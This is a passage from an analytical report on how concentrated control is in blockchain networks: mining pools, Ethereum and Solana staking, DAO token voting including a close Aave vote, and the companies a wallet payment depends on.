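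Hardly anyone mines Bitcoin without a pool. Independent miners found 41 blocks in 2026 up to 28 November, 12 of them in November, according to EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026* (2026). That is fewer than one in a thousand of the roughly 48,000 blocks the network adds in that time.

The closure of the mining pool run by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance shows how easily miners can move. The pool opened in April 2020 and once had more than 2 percent of the network's computing power. Its computing power fell by about 65 percent between December 2025 and October 2026, from 26 to 9.2 exahashes (quintillions of attempts) per second. In the week before its scheduled closure on 10 November, it found one block out of about 925, according to 中财网's *币安比特币矿池一周仅挖出一个区块 即将停止运营* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. The report warns that luck affects such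 small counts, but a pool that still had 9.2 exahashes per second would have had about 1 percent of the network and could expect about nine blocks a week. The chance of its finding one or none is below 1 in 500, so most of the remaining miners had probably left already.

Miners can switch pools without turning off their machines. But 中财网 expects many of Binance's former miners to choose Foundry, AntPool or F2Pool, which would make these leading pools larger. The effect is small, since Binance's pool had only 1 or 2 percent of the network. In the model of Cong and colleagues, large pools grow more slowly because they charge higher fees, but the model doesn't include miners moving to larger pools when small ones shut down.

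Bitcoin miners also compete with AI companies for electricity. Mining companies already have buildings with large grid connections, which AI data centers need too, and some have found that hosting AI pays better than mining. Core Scientific, one of the largest American miners, began converting sites for the AI cloud company CoreWeave in 2024.

This loss is hard to measure from the ledger. The software resets the difficulty of mining every 2,016 blocks, and a lower difficulty means miners have been running less computing power. The difficulty fell by 9.13 percent on 14 November 2026 (NewsBTC, *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room*, 2026). Thirteen days later it rose by 7.61 percent (BTC Mining Markets, *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760*, 2026), to about 2 percent below its level before the fall. A site rebuilt for AI does not return to mining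 within two weeks, so most of the November dip probably had a more temporary cause, such as power prices or the price of bitcoin.

The late November rise cut each machine's expected earnings by about 7 percent, and departures have the opposite effect, raising the earnings of miners who stay. A move into AI could make mining more or less concentrated, depending on which miners move. If the biggest companies convert their sites, ownership of the remaining machines becomes more even. But if only the biggest companies can attract AI customers, they gain a second income that small miners lack. Block counts can't show whether ownership is becoming more concentrated, because blocks carry the names of pools rather than machine owners.

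### Ethereum's largest stakers

*Your Loss is My Gain* (Yang, Yaish and colleagues, 2026) lists the 50 largest stakers on Ethereum as of February 2026, using data from a public dashboard. The top six held just over half of all staked coins.

| Staker | Type of business | Share (percent) | Running total (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lido | Liquid staking | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Binance | Exchange | 9.2 | 32.6 |
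| ether.fi | Liquid restaking | 6.4 | 39.0 |
| Coinbase | Exchange | 4.8 | 43.9 |
| Figment | Staking pool | 4.0 | 47.8 |
| Kraken | Exchange | 3.8 | 51.6 |

(Liquid restaking is liquid staking in which the same coins also serve as a deposit for other services.)

Lido and Binance together hold just under the one-third share needed to stop blocks from becoming final. Adding ether.fi takes them past it, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 3 at a threshold of one third. It is 6 at one half and 18 at two thirds. Stake looks less concentrated when measured by the HHI. The listed stakers contribute about 0.075, or 750 on the scale regulators use, far below the 1,800 at which American regulators call a market highly concentrated. That figure would reassure competition authorities, who worry about firms that can raise prices, but it is less reassuring here because three businesses could stall the network.

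The 18 exchanges on the list together hold about 23 percent of the stake, nearly the same as Lido. Only one of the 50 entries is a solo staker, with 0.02 percent. The dashboard gives each business a single label, so Binance counts as an exchange even though it also issues a liquid staking token. Yang and colleagues estimate that liquid staking and staking pools have held more than half of the stake for most of Ethereum's proof-of-stake history, and they treat this as a lower bound because of the single labels.

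Lido's share came close to one third in 2023, a year after its token holders voted against limiting it. By late 2025 Lido managed about 9.5 million ether, around 28 percent of the total staked (Hasbrouck, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Market Inefficiency in Cryptoasset Markets*). By February 2026 it had 8.7 million out of about 37 million. The two sources may count slightly differently, but they suggest that about half of the recent fall in Lido's share came from withdrawals and half from growth elsewhere.

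Lido's share of stake fell by roughly a quarter to a third from its high point, which is evidence against the "winner-take-all" dynamic that Bourgoin and colleagues described for staking tokens. Lido's token was by far the most widely traded, so its network effect should have drawn in more and more stakers. One possible reason it didn't, suggested by the simple model of staking tokens, is that extra size adds little once a token is easy enough to sell. Much of the stake outside Lido still belongs to other large businesses, so Lido's decline has made the network less dependent on one company without returning control to individuals.

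Lido also relies on a set of outside operators to run validators with its users' coins. If a government ordered one operator to block a payment, the order would affect only that operator's part of the 23 percent. But a fault in Lido's contracts, or a decision about which operators may serve it, would affect all of it. Much as with a mining pool, counting Lido as one party overstates concentration for some dangers and is correct for others.

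### Builders and relays

The table of stakers shows who votes on Ethereum's blocks, but most validators no longer choose what their blocks contain. Specialists called builders collect transactions, arrange them for profit and bid to have their version used. The bids go through relays, which show the validator the price but reveal the contents only after the validator has committed to the block. Without a relay, a validator could copy a builder's arrangement and keep the profit.

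Block building has been far more concentrated than staking. In 2024 two builders, Beaverbuild and Titan, assembled most of Ethereum's blocks, and a handful of relays carried nearly all the bids. Those figures are two years old, and the market can change quickly because builders have to win a separate auction for each block and have no stake that guarantees them a future share. But a builder that receives more private orders from traders can make more valuable blocks, win more auctions and so attract more orders, a network effect that helps a leader stay ahead.

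A relay can also refuse to pass on blocks with certain transactions, and some relays did so after American sanctions in 2022. A payment's chances of being included in a block therefore depended on a few companies that a list of stakers would not show. Ethereum's developers accepted concentration among builders partly to prevent it among validators. If a small validator can sell the right to build its block to the best builder, it earns about as much per block as a large one and has less reason to join a pool.

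### Fifteen months of departures from Solana

The most detailed recent study, *Does Delegation Deliver?* (Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues, 2026), covers Solana's validators. It uses Solana's public records from 9 December 2024 to 15 March 2026, a period in which 2,060 different validators took part. Anyone can run a validator, and coin owners can delegate their stake to one without running their own. The validator keeps a commission from the rewards and passes the rest to its delegators.

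The number of active validators fell 44.5 percent, from 1,397 to 775, but it still took about 20 of them to hold a blocking third of the stake and about 80 to hold two thirds. The validators that left were small, and the group at the top barely changed. The blocking group appeared to become broader, rising from 1.4 to 2.6 percent of validators, only because the total fell.

Small validators left mainly because their revenue didn't cover their fixed costs, as the fixed-cost models predict. Whatever its stake, a validator pays 2.16 SOL (Solana's currency) in voting fees per "epoch" of about two days. With hardware included, estimated costs were 2.4 SOL per epoch at the start of the study and 2.8 at the end. Revenue, however, rises in proportion to stake. At the start, the median validator earned only 2 to 3 SOL per epoch, while the average was at least ten times higher because the largest validators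 earned so much. At times, 45 percent of validators were running at a loss. Of those that left, 78 percent were losing money at the time, while 71 percent of those that stayed were profitable on average.

About 71 percent of the validators that left had once received a subsidy from the Solana Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network, and became unprofitable after losing it. The foundation pays the voting costs of new validators for a year and matches part of their stake if they meet its performance requirements. Its spending thus accounted for part of the earlier count of nearly 1,400 validators. The subsidy seldom helped small operators grow large enough to survive without it.

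The dollar price of SOL fell from $221 to $88 in the same period, and Sokoto and colleagues say that a smaller, better-funded group of validators is a natural response when a network is worth less. Some of the exits may therefore have been efficient. But the fall in price can explain only part of the pressure on validators' profits. About 80 percent of their costs were voting fees, which are paid in SOL, and most of their revenue is in SOL too, so the fall made hardware more expensive relative to revenue but not voting. The profit figures are also estimates. The study applied one schedule of cloud rental prices to every validator, and a validator with its own cheap hardware may have made money where the estimate shows a loss.

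Stake is even more concentrated among the accounts that delegate it than among validators. The number of delegating accounts grew from about 450,000 to 600,000, yet 10 to 17 of them controlled a third of the stake throughout, and 80 to 135 controlled two thirds. These accounts can decide which validators become large. Many may belong to intermediaries, such as exchanges or staking pools, which allocate the coins of thousands of owners, so the figures measure who directs the stake, not who owns it. They could also understate the concentration, because one party can have several accounts. Several accounts hold almost exactly 5 million SOL each, which suggests that someone divided a larger sum.

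Intermediaries that Sokoto and colleagues could identify directed about 35 percent of the stake: 17 percent through delegation programs, 10 percent through staking pools and 8 percent through exchanges. The delegation programs exist largely to spread power among validators. The foundation's program directs 5.7 percent of the stake and supports small and new validators. DoubleZero's directs 3.1 percent and favors neglected regions such as South America, and Firedancer's directs 1.9 percent and rewards validators that use an alternative version of the software. Each program makes the validators more varied but gives its managers more influence over which ones survive. In the study's statistical model, a typical validator's chance of gaining stake was 61 percent with the foundation's approval and 29 percent without it, but the model can't separate the effect of approval from the effect of the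 qualities that earned it.

Stake has also become more concentrated geographically. Validators in Germany held about 10 percent of it at the start and 30 percent at the end, and on some dates, including in January 2026, they alone held a blocking third. The share held in the top five countries rose from 70 to 80 percent. Most of Germany's growth came from validators moving to data centers in Frankfurt, which has one of the world's largest internet exchange points. Solana adds a block every 0.4 seconds, so a validator near the others earns more because it receives data sooner. A power failure or court order in one country could affect all the validators there at once, even if each has a different owner.

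Proximity also helps validators sell the order of transactions. On Solana, the company Jito runs auctions in which traders pay for a particular position in a block, and validators far from its servers in Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Tokyo may receive the bids too late. The median validator still earns very little from these auctions, but Sokoto and colleagues expect this income to matter more as the network issues fewer new coins, which would give validators more reason to locate near those cities and make them more reliant on Jito.

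As a remedy, they propose that a validator's rewards should rise less than in proportion to its stake. They also expect large validators to have less of an advantage on networks with built-in limits, such as Sui, which caps any validator's voting power at 10 percent. The proposed reward rule faces the difficulty that Kwon and colleagues proved for such rules, because a large operator could split its stake among several validators. Each extra validator would have to pay its own voting fees, but these would be a minor expense for an operator with a large stake. Caps like Sui's have the same weakness if the network cannot tell who is behind each validator.

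### Comparing networks, and why the method matters

Tylinski and colleagues compared the distribution of power on five networks between January 2022 and July 2024. They report an inverted Gini coefficient, in which 1 means perfect equality. The table shows their approximate results converted back to the standard Gini coefficient.

| Network | Participants in the data | Gini, 2023 to mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
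| Hedera | 32 nodes | 0.1 |
| Bitcoin | 27 pools and miners | just above 0.6 |
| Ethereum | 100 pools and stakers | 0.85 |
| Cardano | 2,648 pools and stakers | just above 0.85 |
| Algorand | 18,200 addresses | close to 1 |

Hedera ranks as the most equal, but it restricts who may run a node. Its 32 participants are equal partly because someone selected them, which is the opposite of what most people mean by a decentralized design. Inequality also rises almost exactly in line with the number of participants in the data, as the Gini tends to do when the count includes many tiny holders. The Bitcoin data leave out unlabeled miners, who had almost a fifth of the computing power. The ranking is therefore poor evidence that Algorand is easier to capture than Bitcoin, and Tylinski and colleagues warn that it does not show any network to be more decentralized than Bitcoin overall.

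Measurements of change within one network are more reliable, as long as the method stays the same. Bitcoin mining became markedly less equal during 2022 and then stabilized. Tylinski and colleagues attribute this to the dominance of a few large pools, but that mostly describes the change without explaining it.

Ovezik and colleagues tested how much such results depend on the researcher's choices. The length of the period measured matters most for Bitcoin, which adds only about 144 blocks a day. Samples of that size failed a statistical test of reliability more than half the time, yet 5 of the 15 earlier studies that analyzed blocks used fewer than 150, and one used 20.

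Omitting miners who won nothing can lower the Gini substantially. If three miners win 3, 2 and 1 blocks in a week, the Gini is 0.22. Counting a fourth miner who took part but won nothing raises it to 0.42. None of the studies that Ovezik and colleagues reviewed had treated the number of active participants as a separate question. They calculated Bitcoin's Gini once with only each week's winners and once with everyone who had won a block between 2018 and 2024, and the results differed widely. The first calculation omits active miners who won nothing that week, while the second includes miners who had quit years before, so the true value lies between the two.

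In studies of coin ownership, the measured trend in inequality can depend on how many of the richest addresses are included. The trend among the 100 richest Bitcoin addresses is almost unrelated to the trend among the richest 500 or 1,000. Excluding only addresses that hold too little to pay a transaction fee is safer, because the trend stays almost the same as for all addresses. For block production, Ovezik and colleagues recommend applying no cut-off, using a window of at least seven days, and measuring concentration with either the HHI or the Nakamoto coefficient with a threshold suited to the system.

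Ovezik and colleagues infer that proof of stake is better than proof of work at turning participation into evenness, because the two moved together on the proof-of-stake networks they studied but not on the proof-of-work ones. Solana, which uses proof of stake, makes that inference doubtful as a general rule. Between 2024 and 2026 it lost nearly half of its validators, while its Nakamoto coefficient, the number of validators needed to block the network, hardly moved. The two measures therefore give conflicting pictures of how Solana's decentralization changed, and neither shows the shift to Germany.

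### Ownership, collusion and willingness to leave

A ledger records addresses but not their owners, so researchers rely on labels drawn from company statements, known addresses and guesswork. Yang and colleagues began with a dataset of such labels, which assigned about 1.89 million of 1.97 million Ethereum validators to a staking business or other operator. Mining pools usually sign their blocks, which helps identify the pool but not its owner. BTC.com's blocks looked no different after the company BIT Mining bought the pool, so Ovezik and colleagues could combine the two only because the purchase was public.

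Collusion is harder still to detect. If a payment waits for hours, the large pools may have agreed to exclude it, or the sender may have offered too low a fee. Researchers can look for payments that offered a good fee and still waited, but even then each pool might have excluded them independently to obey the same law. A Nakamoto coefficient of three means that three parties would have to agree, but it doesn't measure how easily they could. Three rivals in different countries are a better safeguard than three companies with the same bank or regulator.

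There is more evidence about willingness to leave, at least when money is at stake. On Solana, a validator's stake has a 47 percent chance of growing in the two days after an ordinary epoch. Sokoto and colleagues found that raising the commission lowers this chance by 20 percentage points, and cutting the commission raises it by 19. Some of the response comes from pools that move coins by formula. Many individuals are less attentive, and 309 validators switched between commissions of 0 and 100 percent, two of them more than 170 times each, possibly to take the full rewards of delegators who weren't watching.

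On Ethereum, money seems to move less freely. Hasbrouck and colleagues compared the returns from three uses of ether between January 2023 and September 2025: staking it directly, lending it, and staking it through Lido and then lending the resulting token. If investors moved to whichever paid best, the returns should have risen and fallen together in a predictable way. They did not, even after the researchers allowed for the risk that Lido's token might lose its parity with ether, and they concluded that something was stopping capital from moving. Lido keeps 10 percent of staking rewards, which cost its users about a third of a percentage point a year in this period, apparently too little to make many of them run their own machines.

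All of these are reactions to price, and a delegator who leaves a validator for raising its commission may not leave one for censoring a payment. Solana validators that stop working provide a partial test, since their delegators lose rewards and the network becomes less reliable. Validators that were still offline after two days were 13 percentage points less likely to have gained stake. After forty days the difference was 6 points, but only nine validators in the comparison had stayed offline that long. Sokoto and colleagues conclude that delegators respond far more consistently to commissions and to the foundation's approval than to reliability.

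## Measurements of token ownership and voting

Owners of governance tokens have more direct control than people who delegate coins to a validator, because they can vote on a project's rules and spending, but most never vote. In many DAOs, a few accounts have enough votes to decide almost anything. Identifying those accounts takes some care, because the largest balances on the ledger often belong to addresses that can't or don't vote.

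### How projects first hand out tokens

A project usually creates most of its tokens at once and divides them among several groups. Founders and employees receive some as pay, investors buy some early, and users may get some free in an "airdrop". The project keeps more tokens in a treasury, which token holders can vote to spend. Insiders' tokens normally vest, which means the owners gain full rights to them only over several years.

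*Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper by Born, Gati and colleagues, describes how some large projects distributed their tokens. Uniswap, an exchange that runs as a set of programs on Ethereum, issued 1 billion UNI tokens in September 2020. Users got 15 percent in an airdrop, team members, investors and advisers got 40 percent, and the treasury got 45 percent. The treasury doesn't vote, so insiders received 73 percent of the tokens that could be used to vote. Aave, a lending service, gave 13 million of its 16 million tokens to owners of an older token, LEND, which carried over any existing inequality in LEND ownership.

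Token ownership gives control because each token carries one vote. On Uniswap, a proposal needs a majority of the votes cast and a quorum, or minimum turnout, of 40 million votes to pass. Submitting a proposal requires 2.5 million votes. Holders who don't want to follow every vote can assign their votes to a delegate and keep their tokens.

Treasury and unvested tokens should not be used to vote, since nobody fully owns them yet. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines the program code and ledger records of 48 active DAOs with large treasuries. One DAO had allowed its treasury's tokens to be registered to vote, and five had allowed this for unvested tokens. In 19 of the 48, the rules set no limit on how many new tokens the DAO can create, so a majority could vote to issue more to people it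 favors.

### One ledger, several answers

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about a token from the same ledger, depending on their rule for which addresses count as holders. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (Liu, Ji and Lin, 2026) measured the ownership of UNI and LINK in the spring of 2026, changing only that rule. LINK is the token of a service that supplies outside data to blockchains. The table gives the resulting HHI on the scale regulators use, where a score above 1,800 means high concentration.

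| Addresses counted | UNI | LINK |
|---|---|---|
| All with a positive balance | 872 | 135 |
| All except the burn address | 949 | 135 |
| All except the burn address and the project's own | 109 | 115 |
| All, with addresses of the same known owner merged | 962 | 562 |
| Only those that moved tokens in a 90-day period | 2,336 | 135 |

(Tokens sent to a burn address are lost for good.)

UNI looks highly concentrated in the last row because only 4 percent of its holders, including the treasury, moved any tokens in those 90 days. It looks widely spread in the third row because that row excludes the burn address and the project's own addresses, which account for about 95 percent of the 872 points in the first row. LINK's HHI quadruples when Liu and colleagues merge addresses, mainly because the project keeps 21 percent of the supply in seven equal wallets. Those wallets add 63 points to the index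 when counted as seven holders with 3 percent each, but 441 when counted as one holder with 21 percent.

The Gini coefficient, by contrast, is 0.998 for UNI and 0.990 for LINK, and it varies by less than 0.003 across the range. How concentrated the tokens look also depends on the comparison. Both look extremely unequal next to American household wealth, which has a Gini of about 0.75, but open and competitive next to the card networks Visa and Mastercard, whose market has an HHI of 5,150.

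Neither comparison fits a vote, where the relevant measure is how few holders can reach the threshold. Uniswap's treasury alone holds enough UNI to meet the quorum, but it can't vote. When Liu and colleagues exclude addresses that can't vote, two addresses are enough, and this remains true when they also exclude exchanges. A token with an HHI of 109, which any regulator would call unconcentrated, can therefore have a Nakamoto coefficient of two at the quorum threshold. The number may be even lower, because UNI carries no votes until its owner delegates them, and many owners never do.

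Small technical choices can matter as much as these. For an earlier draft, Liu and colleagues used software that kept only one transfer between each pair of addresses instead of adding them all up. This error dropped about 85 percent of the volume among the busiest addresses and produced a finding about who holds wealth on the LINK ledger. They withdrew the finding after correcting the error.

### Tokens at exchanges

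An address with a large balance may belong to one rich owner or to an exchange that holds tokens for thousands of customers. Born and colleagues found nine addresses labeled as Binance's, which together held about 10 percent of all AAVE tokens. Public data don't show how much of that belonged to Binance and how much to its customers. Counting Binance as one owner exaggerates the inequality of wealth, but it doesn't exaggerate the concentration of voting power if Binance votes with its customers' tokens.

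Exchanges usually don't vote with their customers' coins. When Binance registered to vote on Uniswap in 2022, a strong public outcry led it to withdraw and call the registration a mistake. But only custom and reputation held it back, and in the Steem takeover of 2020 exchanges did vote with customers' coins. Customers also have little legal protection. Pahari and colleagues point out that in the bankruptcies of Celsius and FTX, depositors ranked as unsecured creditors, as though they had lent their coins to the company.

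Tokens held at an exchange affect control even if the exchange doesn't vote with them, because they reduce the number of votes that can be cast. In September 2025, centralized exchanges held on average more than 10 percent of the tokens outside treasuries and vesting schemes, and trading and lending programs held another 3.5 percent. Of the 48 DAOs, 36 require owners to register tokens before voting, and in 14 of those, exchanges and these programs held more tokens than owners had registered. Owners had registered only 19 percent of all UNI, so less than 10 percent of the supply was enough for a majority of the eligible votes.

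### Turnout and the largest delegates

The most recent broad count, *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026), covers the delegated votes of 52 DAOs on 5 October 2026. In the median DAO, the largest delegate had 42 percent of the delegated votes, the five largest had 89 percent and the ten largest had 98 percent. Two delegates were enough for a majority. Across each DAO's latest proposals (up to 20), median turnout was 4.3 percent of all tokens.

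Measured turnout is low partly because the total includes tokens that can't vote. In the median DAO in Pahari and colleagues' sample, about 79 percent of tokens were outside treasuries and vesting schemes. If the same share held here, turnout among eligible tokens would still be only about 5.5 percent.

Low quorums give some large delegates a lot of power. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where Madhwal and colleagues could make the calculation, the largest delegate alone had enough votes to meet the quorum. That delegate could pass a proposal that nobody else opposed, but could still lose to a larger opposing vote. In another 11 DAOs, the quorum was larger than all the votes that holders had delegated, so no proposal could pass until more holders took part.

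Madhwal and colleagues used an unusual sample. They started with 7,864 organizations on Tally, a website for DAO voting, and ended with 54. More than half of the 7,864 had no recorded proposal, and many others were tests or lacked a token on a live blockchain. These and some smaller cuts left 636, and the researchers could match only 80 of those to market data by token name. They also left out DAOs that vote only off the blockchain. Fewer than half of the 54 had completed a vote in the previous year, so dormant projects could have distorted the averages. But dormant projects don't explain the finding about quorums, because the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone in 14 of the 23 active DAOs with usable data.

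DAOs with more valuable tokens had more holders and more delegates, but their votes were not clearly more evenly spread. Only 28 DAOs had the data for this comparison, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The evidence on change over time is also thin. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) found that concentration on Uniswap fell gradually between September 2020 and April 2022, though the top voter still cast 46 percent of the votes on average. Born and colleagues found little change in four projects between November 2022 and May 2023.

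*Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a review of research on DAOs, cites an analysis of 872 DAOs which found that in 7.5 percent of them, developers, administrators and other insiders had enough votes on average to decide matters alone. It also cites evidence that people who could change a result rarely do so. That is some reassurance about how large holders behave, but they may also have no need to vote when nobody proposes anything they dislike. The review also reports that people who manage proposals trade on inside knowledge of them and beat the market by 9.5 percent.

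Delegation concentrates voting power less than its critics suggest. Pahari and colleagues compared the share of votes held by the ten largest delegates in each DAO with the share held by the ten largest voters before delegation. The difference was negligible in about 40 percent of the DAOs that allow delegation. It was more than 5 percentage points in a fifth of the DAOs in the study, and 19.5 points at Gitcoin, which funds open-source software. The exception was 0x, where delegation spread votes more widely, probably because 0x is the only one of these DAOs that lets an owner divide votes among several delegates. In most of the DAOs, ownership was already so concentrated that delegation could add little. The ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power in 39 of the 48.

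### Why most holders don't vote

Suppose someone owns $1,000 of a token, and the right decision on a proposal would raise its price by 1 percent, or $10 for that owner. If their vote has a one in a thousand chance of deciding the outcome, voting is worth one cent to them, which is less than the value of the time it takes to read the proposal. An owner with $10 million has $100,000 at stake and a much better chance of deciding the outcome. If owners act only out of self-interest, then large owners will vote and small ones won't. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022) found a similar pattern in its early data, where delegates with more votes used them more often.

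Direct evidence about holders' motives is much weaker. *QOC DAO* (2025) repeats the explanation that proposals are complicated and that many members don't feel informed enough to vote, and *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) listed the causes of turnout among its open research questions. A good survey could establish whether holders know they have votes, whether they understand the proposals, and what they think discourages them from voting. It could not show that simpler proposals would lead more of them to vote, since people often predict their own behavior badly. It would also tend to miss the least interested holders, who are the least likely to answer.

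Many proposals may not deserve a holder's attention. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) sorted nearly 4,000 of them by subject and importance. It rated 202 of the 234 proposals about software upgrades as highly important, but only 5 of the 726 about communications. Holders could sensibly skip most votes if they took part in the important ones, but *QOC DAO* reports that turnout is often very low for those too.

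Some token holders plainly prefer income to votes, judging by what they do with their tokens, which is better evidence than what they say. Curve, an exchange for assets of similar value, gives the most votes and the largest share of its profits to owners who lock up their tokens for four years. Many would rather not wait that long, so they hand their tokens to a service called Convex, which locks them up permanently and keeps the votes. In return, the owner gets a tradable token that still earns most of the profits. By September 2025, Convex had 53 percent of the votes in Curve, and similar services had 57 percent in the DAO Angle and 65 percent in the DAO Balancer. Convex's own token holders decide how to use its votes, so no single person controls them, but the small Curve owners who use Convex have still given up their say.

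The lock-up was meant to stop attackers who had been buying tokens just before a vote, passing a proposal that gave them the treasury, and then selling the tokens. Pahari and colleagues cite a study in which 10 of 28 attacks on DAOs worked this way, and none of the DAOs with lock-ups has suffered one. The lock-up kept out hostile buyers, but it made voting so burdensome for ordinary owners that they gave their votes to an intermediary.

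### A close vote at Aave

One example is a vote at Aave that closed on 1 March 2026. Aave Labs, the company that develops the software, offered to send all revenue from its products to the DAO's treasury and asked the DAO for funding in return. The vote was preliminary and non-binding. Unchained's *Aave DAO Approves Revenue Overhaul and V4 Upgrade in Close Governance Vote* gives the official percentages, and the other figures are calculated from them.

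| Choice | Votes | Percent of votes cast | Percent of all AAVE tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 622,000 | 52.6 | 3.9 |
| Against | 497,000 | 42.0 | 3.1 |
| Abstain | 64,000 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1,183,000 | 100 | 7.4 |

The proposal passed with fewer than 4 percent of the tokens cast in its favor. Marc Zeller, who runs the Aave Chan Initiative and opposed the proposal, published a breakdown of the votes in the forum thread *[TEMP CHECK] Aave Will Win Framework*. The largest independent supporter cast 123,000 votes. A cluster of addresses belonging to Stani Kulechov, the founder of Aave Labs, cast 111,000. The delegate Areta cast 75,000, all of which Zeller says came from Kulechov. Another wallet, which Zeller connects with Aave Labs, cast 47,000.

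Those four blocs supplied 57 percent of the votes in favor, 141,000 fewer than the total against. But any of the three largest could have defeated the proposal by switching sides. Zeller mainly objected that Aave Labs had voted on its own budget. He calculates that without the three blocs he links to the company, the proposal would have lost by 387,000 to 497,000. Zeller was a party to the dispute, and The Block's *'Aave will win' proposal clears temp check with 52.6% backing* treats the connection as an allegation. yyctrader's *Aave DAO Votes to Consolidate All Revenue Under AAVE Token* reports that a later, binding vote passed with 75 percent support and gave Aave Labs $25 million and 75,000 AAVE.

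Turnout had been higher in December 2025, when holders voted on whether the DAO should own Aave's brand. They voted with about 1.8 million tokens, 11 percent of the supply, and rejected the proposal by 995,000 votes to 63,000, with 742,000 abstaining. According to the losing side's account in *[ARFC] $AAVE token alignment. Phase 1*, roughly 100 voters opposed the proposal and 1,100 abstained or voted in favor. If so, the average opponent had about 14 times as many votes as the average voter in the other group. Traders Union's *Stani Kulechov retains power after Aave governance proposal rejected* reports that the three largest holders had more than 58 percent of the voting power and that the second largest was Zeller's group. Aave's biggest voters were evidently rivals, which makes the DAO harder to capture than the percentages alone suggest, though the contest was still among a handful of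 people.

### Public records and company shares

Anyone can check the results of a token vote, which its defenders rightly count as an advantage. Zeller recounted the Aave vote within days, leaving out three of the blocs, and readers could check his arithmetic. But the ledger identifies only addresses, so he had to infer who was behind some of them. Before the vote, someone in the same thread had asked for all the company's wallets to be disclosed, but the vote went ahead without the disclosure. Born and colleagues could not identify about a third of the top voters in the four projects they studied, even after searching by hand. Public records also make it easier to see that one delegate has 42 percent of the votes, but they do not reduce that delegate's share.

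Ownership can be as concentrated in companies as in DAOs, which is another defense of DAOs. Mark Zuckerberg alone controls most of the votes at Meta, and few people think its products are worthless for that reason. But shareholders vote far more than token holders do. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* cites turnout of about 70 percent at American companies' shareholder meetings. Large shareholders must also disclose who they are, and directors who abuse their position can face lawsuits. Some stock exchanges, including Hong Kong's, bar shareholders from voting on deals in which they have a material interest, a rule that might have changed the result at Aave in March. Most DAOs have no comparable protections. Companies also don't claim to be free of central control. d/acc requires that no small group be able to change the system, and a DAO as concentrated as a company fails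 that test.

A better defense is that concentrated votes do little harm if there is little to vote on. Most of Uniswap's trading programs are permanent, so even a majority can't rewrite them. Liu and colleagues found that less than 1 percent of the UNI moving between addresses came from programs that its voters directly control. Voters can also affect trading fees, which the study didn't measure. Many DAOs also delay approved changes for a fixed period, which gives users time to notice a bad decision and withdraw their money.

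These safeguards suit a finished product better than one that needs urgent changes. In March 2023, a bank failure threatened the assets backing the digital dollar issued by MakerDAO, another lending project, and its voters passed emergency measures within 48 hours. Other DAOs let a small council act without a vote. The pocket air testers in Buterin's scene from 2042 need new software within a day after a virus is sequenced, so their program can't be permanent and their users can't have a week to object. Users would have to trust whoever controls the updates, whether a council or a few large voters.

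## Technical inspections of what blockchain users depend on

Several companies can stop a blockchain payment or give its sender false information even though they write no blocks and cast no votes, so counts of miners, validators and token holders leave them out. Engineers find these companies by following a payment step by step or by recording which computers a wallet contacts.

### One payment from a phone

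Suppose Ana wants to send Ben 50 USDC from her phone using MetaMask, a popular Ethereum wallet. USDC is a stablecoin, a token that its issuer, Circle, promises to redeem for one dollar. Her phone can't run an Ethereum node, which keeps a copy of the ledger and needs about 2 terabytes of storage and a 25-megabit-per-second connection, according to *Depermissioning Web3* (Wang and Van Cutsem, 2025). The wallet therefore relies on a node-access company, which runs nodes and answers requests from other people's software. By default, MetaMask uses Infura, and Consensys owns both. Infura depends on Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

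Infura reports Ana's balance and the current fee. She approves the payment, and the wallet signs it with a secret key that stays on her phone. Infura passes the signed payment to other nodes, and a builder, a relay and a validator get it into a block. Every node then runs Circle's token program, which rejects payments to or from any address Circle has frozen. So Ben may receive nothing even if the validators do everything correctly. If he wants dollars in his bank account, he has to send the tokens to an exchange such as Coinbase, which can refuse him as a customer.

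| Party | How it could stop the payment | How it could mislead the user | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet maker | Block it in the app | Show false details, or steal the key through an update | Load the key into another wallet |
| Node-access company | Not pass it on | Report a false balance or history | Choose another company or run a node |
| Cloud host | Shut down the servers | Tamper with the servers | Use a company with servers elsewhere |
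| Builders, relays and validators | Leave it out of their blocks | – | Wait for others to include it |
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze either address | Misstate its reserves | Use another currency |
| Exchange | Refuse the deposit or withdrawal | Misstate the customer's balance | Sell elsewhere |

The user's signature limits what most of these parties can do. Infura can't change the amount or recipient of a signed payment, because other nodes would reject the altered version. It could still cause a loss by supplying false information before the user signs. *Software Supply Chain Security of Web3* (2025) warns that an attacker who took over such a service could invent balances and transactions, and that applications would act on them.

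Some of these parties are also harder to avoid than others. Ana can change her node-access company in the wallet's settings if she knows the setting exists. But if Circle has already frozen her address, she can't exchange her USDC for another currency, and switching wallets doesn't help.

### Marlinspike's disappearing NFT

Moxie Marlinspike, the cryptographer who founded the messaging app Signal, examined these dependencies by building two "web3" applications, which he describes in *My first impressions of web3* (Marlinspike, 2022). Web3 was then the fashionable name for applications that keep their records on a blockchain, and many supporters expected it to free the web from large platforms. Autonomous Art let people pay to add to a shared picture and passed the money to earlier contributors. First Derivative let people create and trade tokens that followed the price of an NFT (non-fungible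 token), which is a ledger entry for one particular item, usually a digital image.

Both applications were ordinary websites, with only their records and the rules for changing them stored on Ethereum. To read the records, each site sent a request to a node-access company and displayed the answer. The company included no proof or even a signature, so users could not check the answer or show afterward that the company had lied. The company could also see what people looked up. Marlinspike found that almost all such applications used either Infura or its competitor Alchemy.

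Marlinspike then made an NFT of his own. Storing an image on Ethereum is expensive, so most NFTs contain only the image's web address. The standard didn't require a hash, a short fingerprint of the image that would have revealed any change. Anyone who controlled the web server could therefore replace the image after someone bought the NFT. Marlinspike set up his server to send different images to different viewers, so his NFT looked one way on the marketplace OpenSea, another way on its rival Rarible, and like a large poop emoji in the buyer's wallet.

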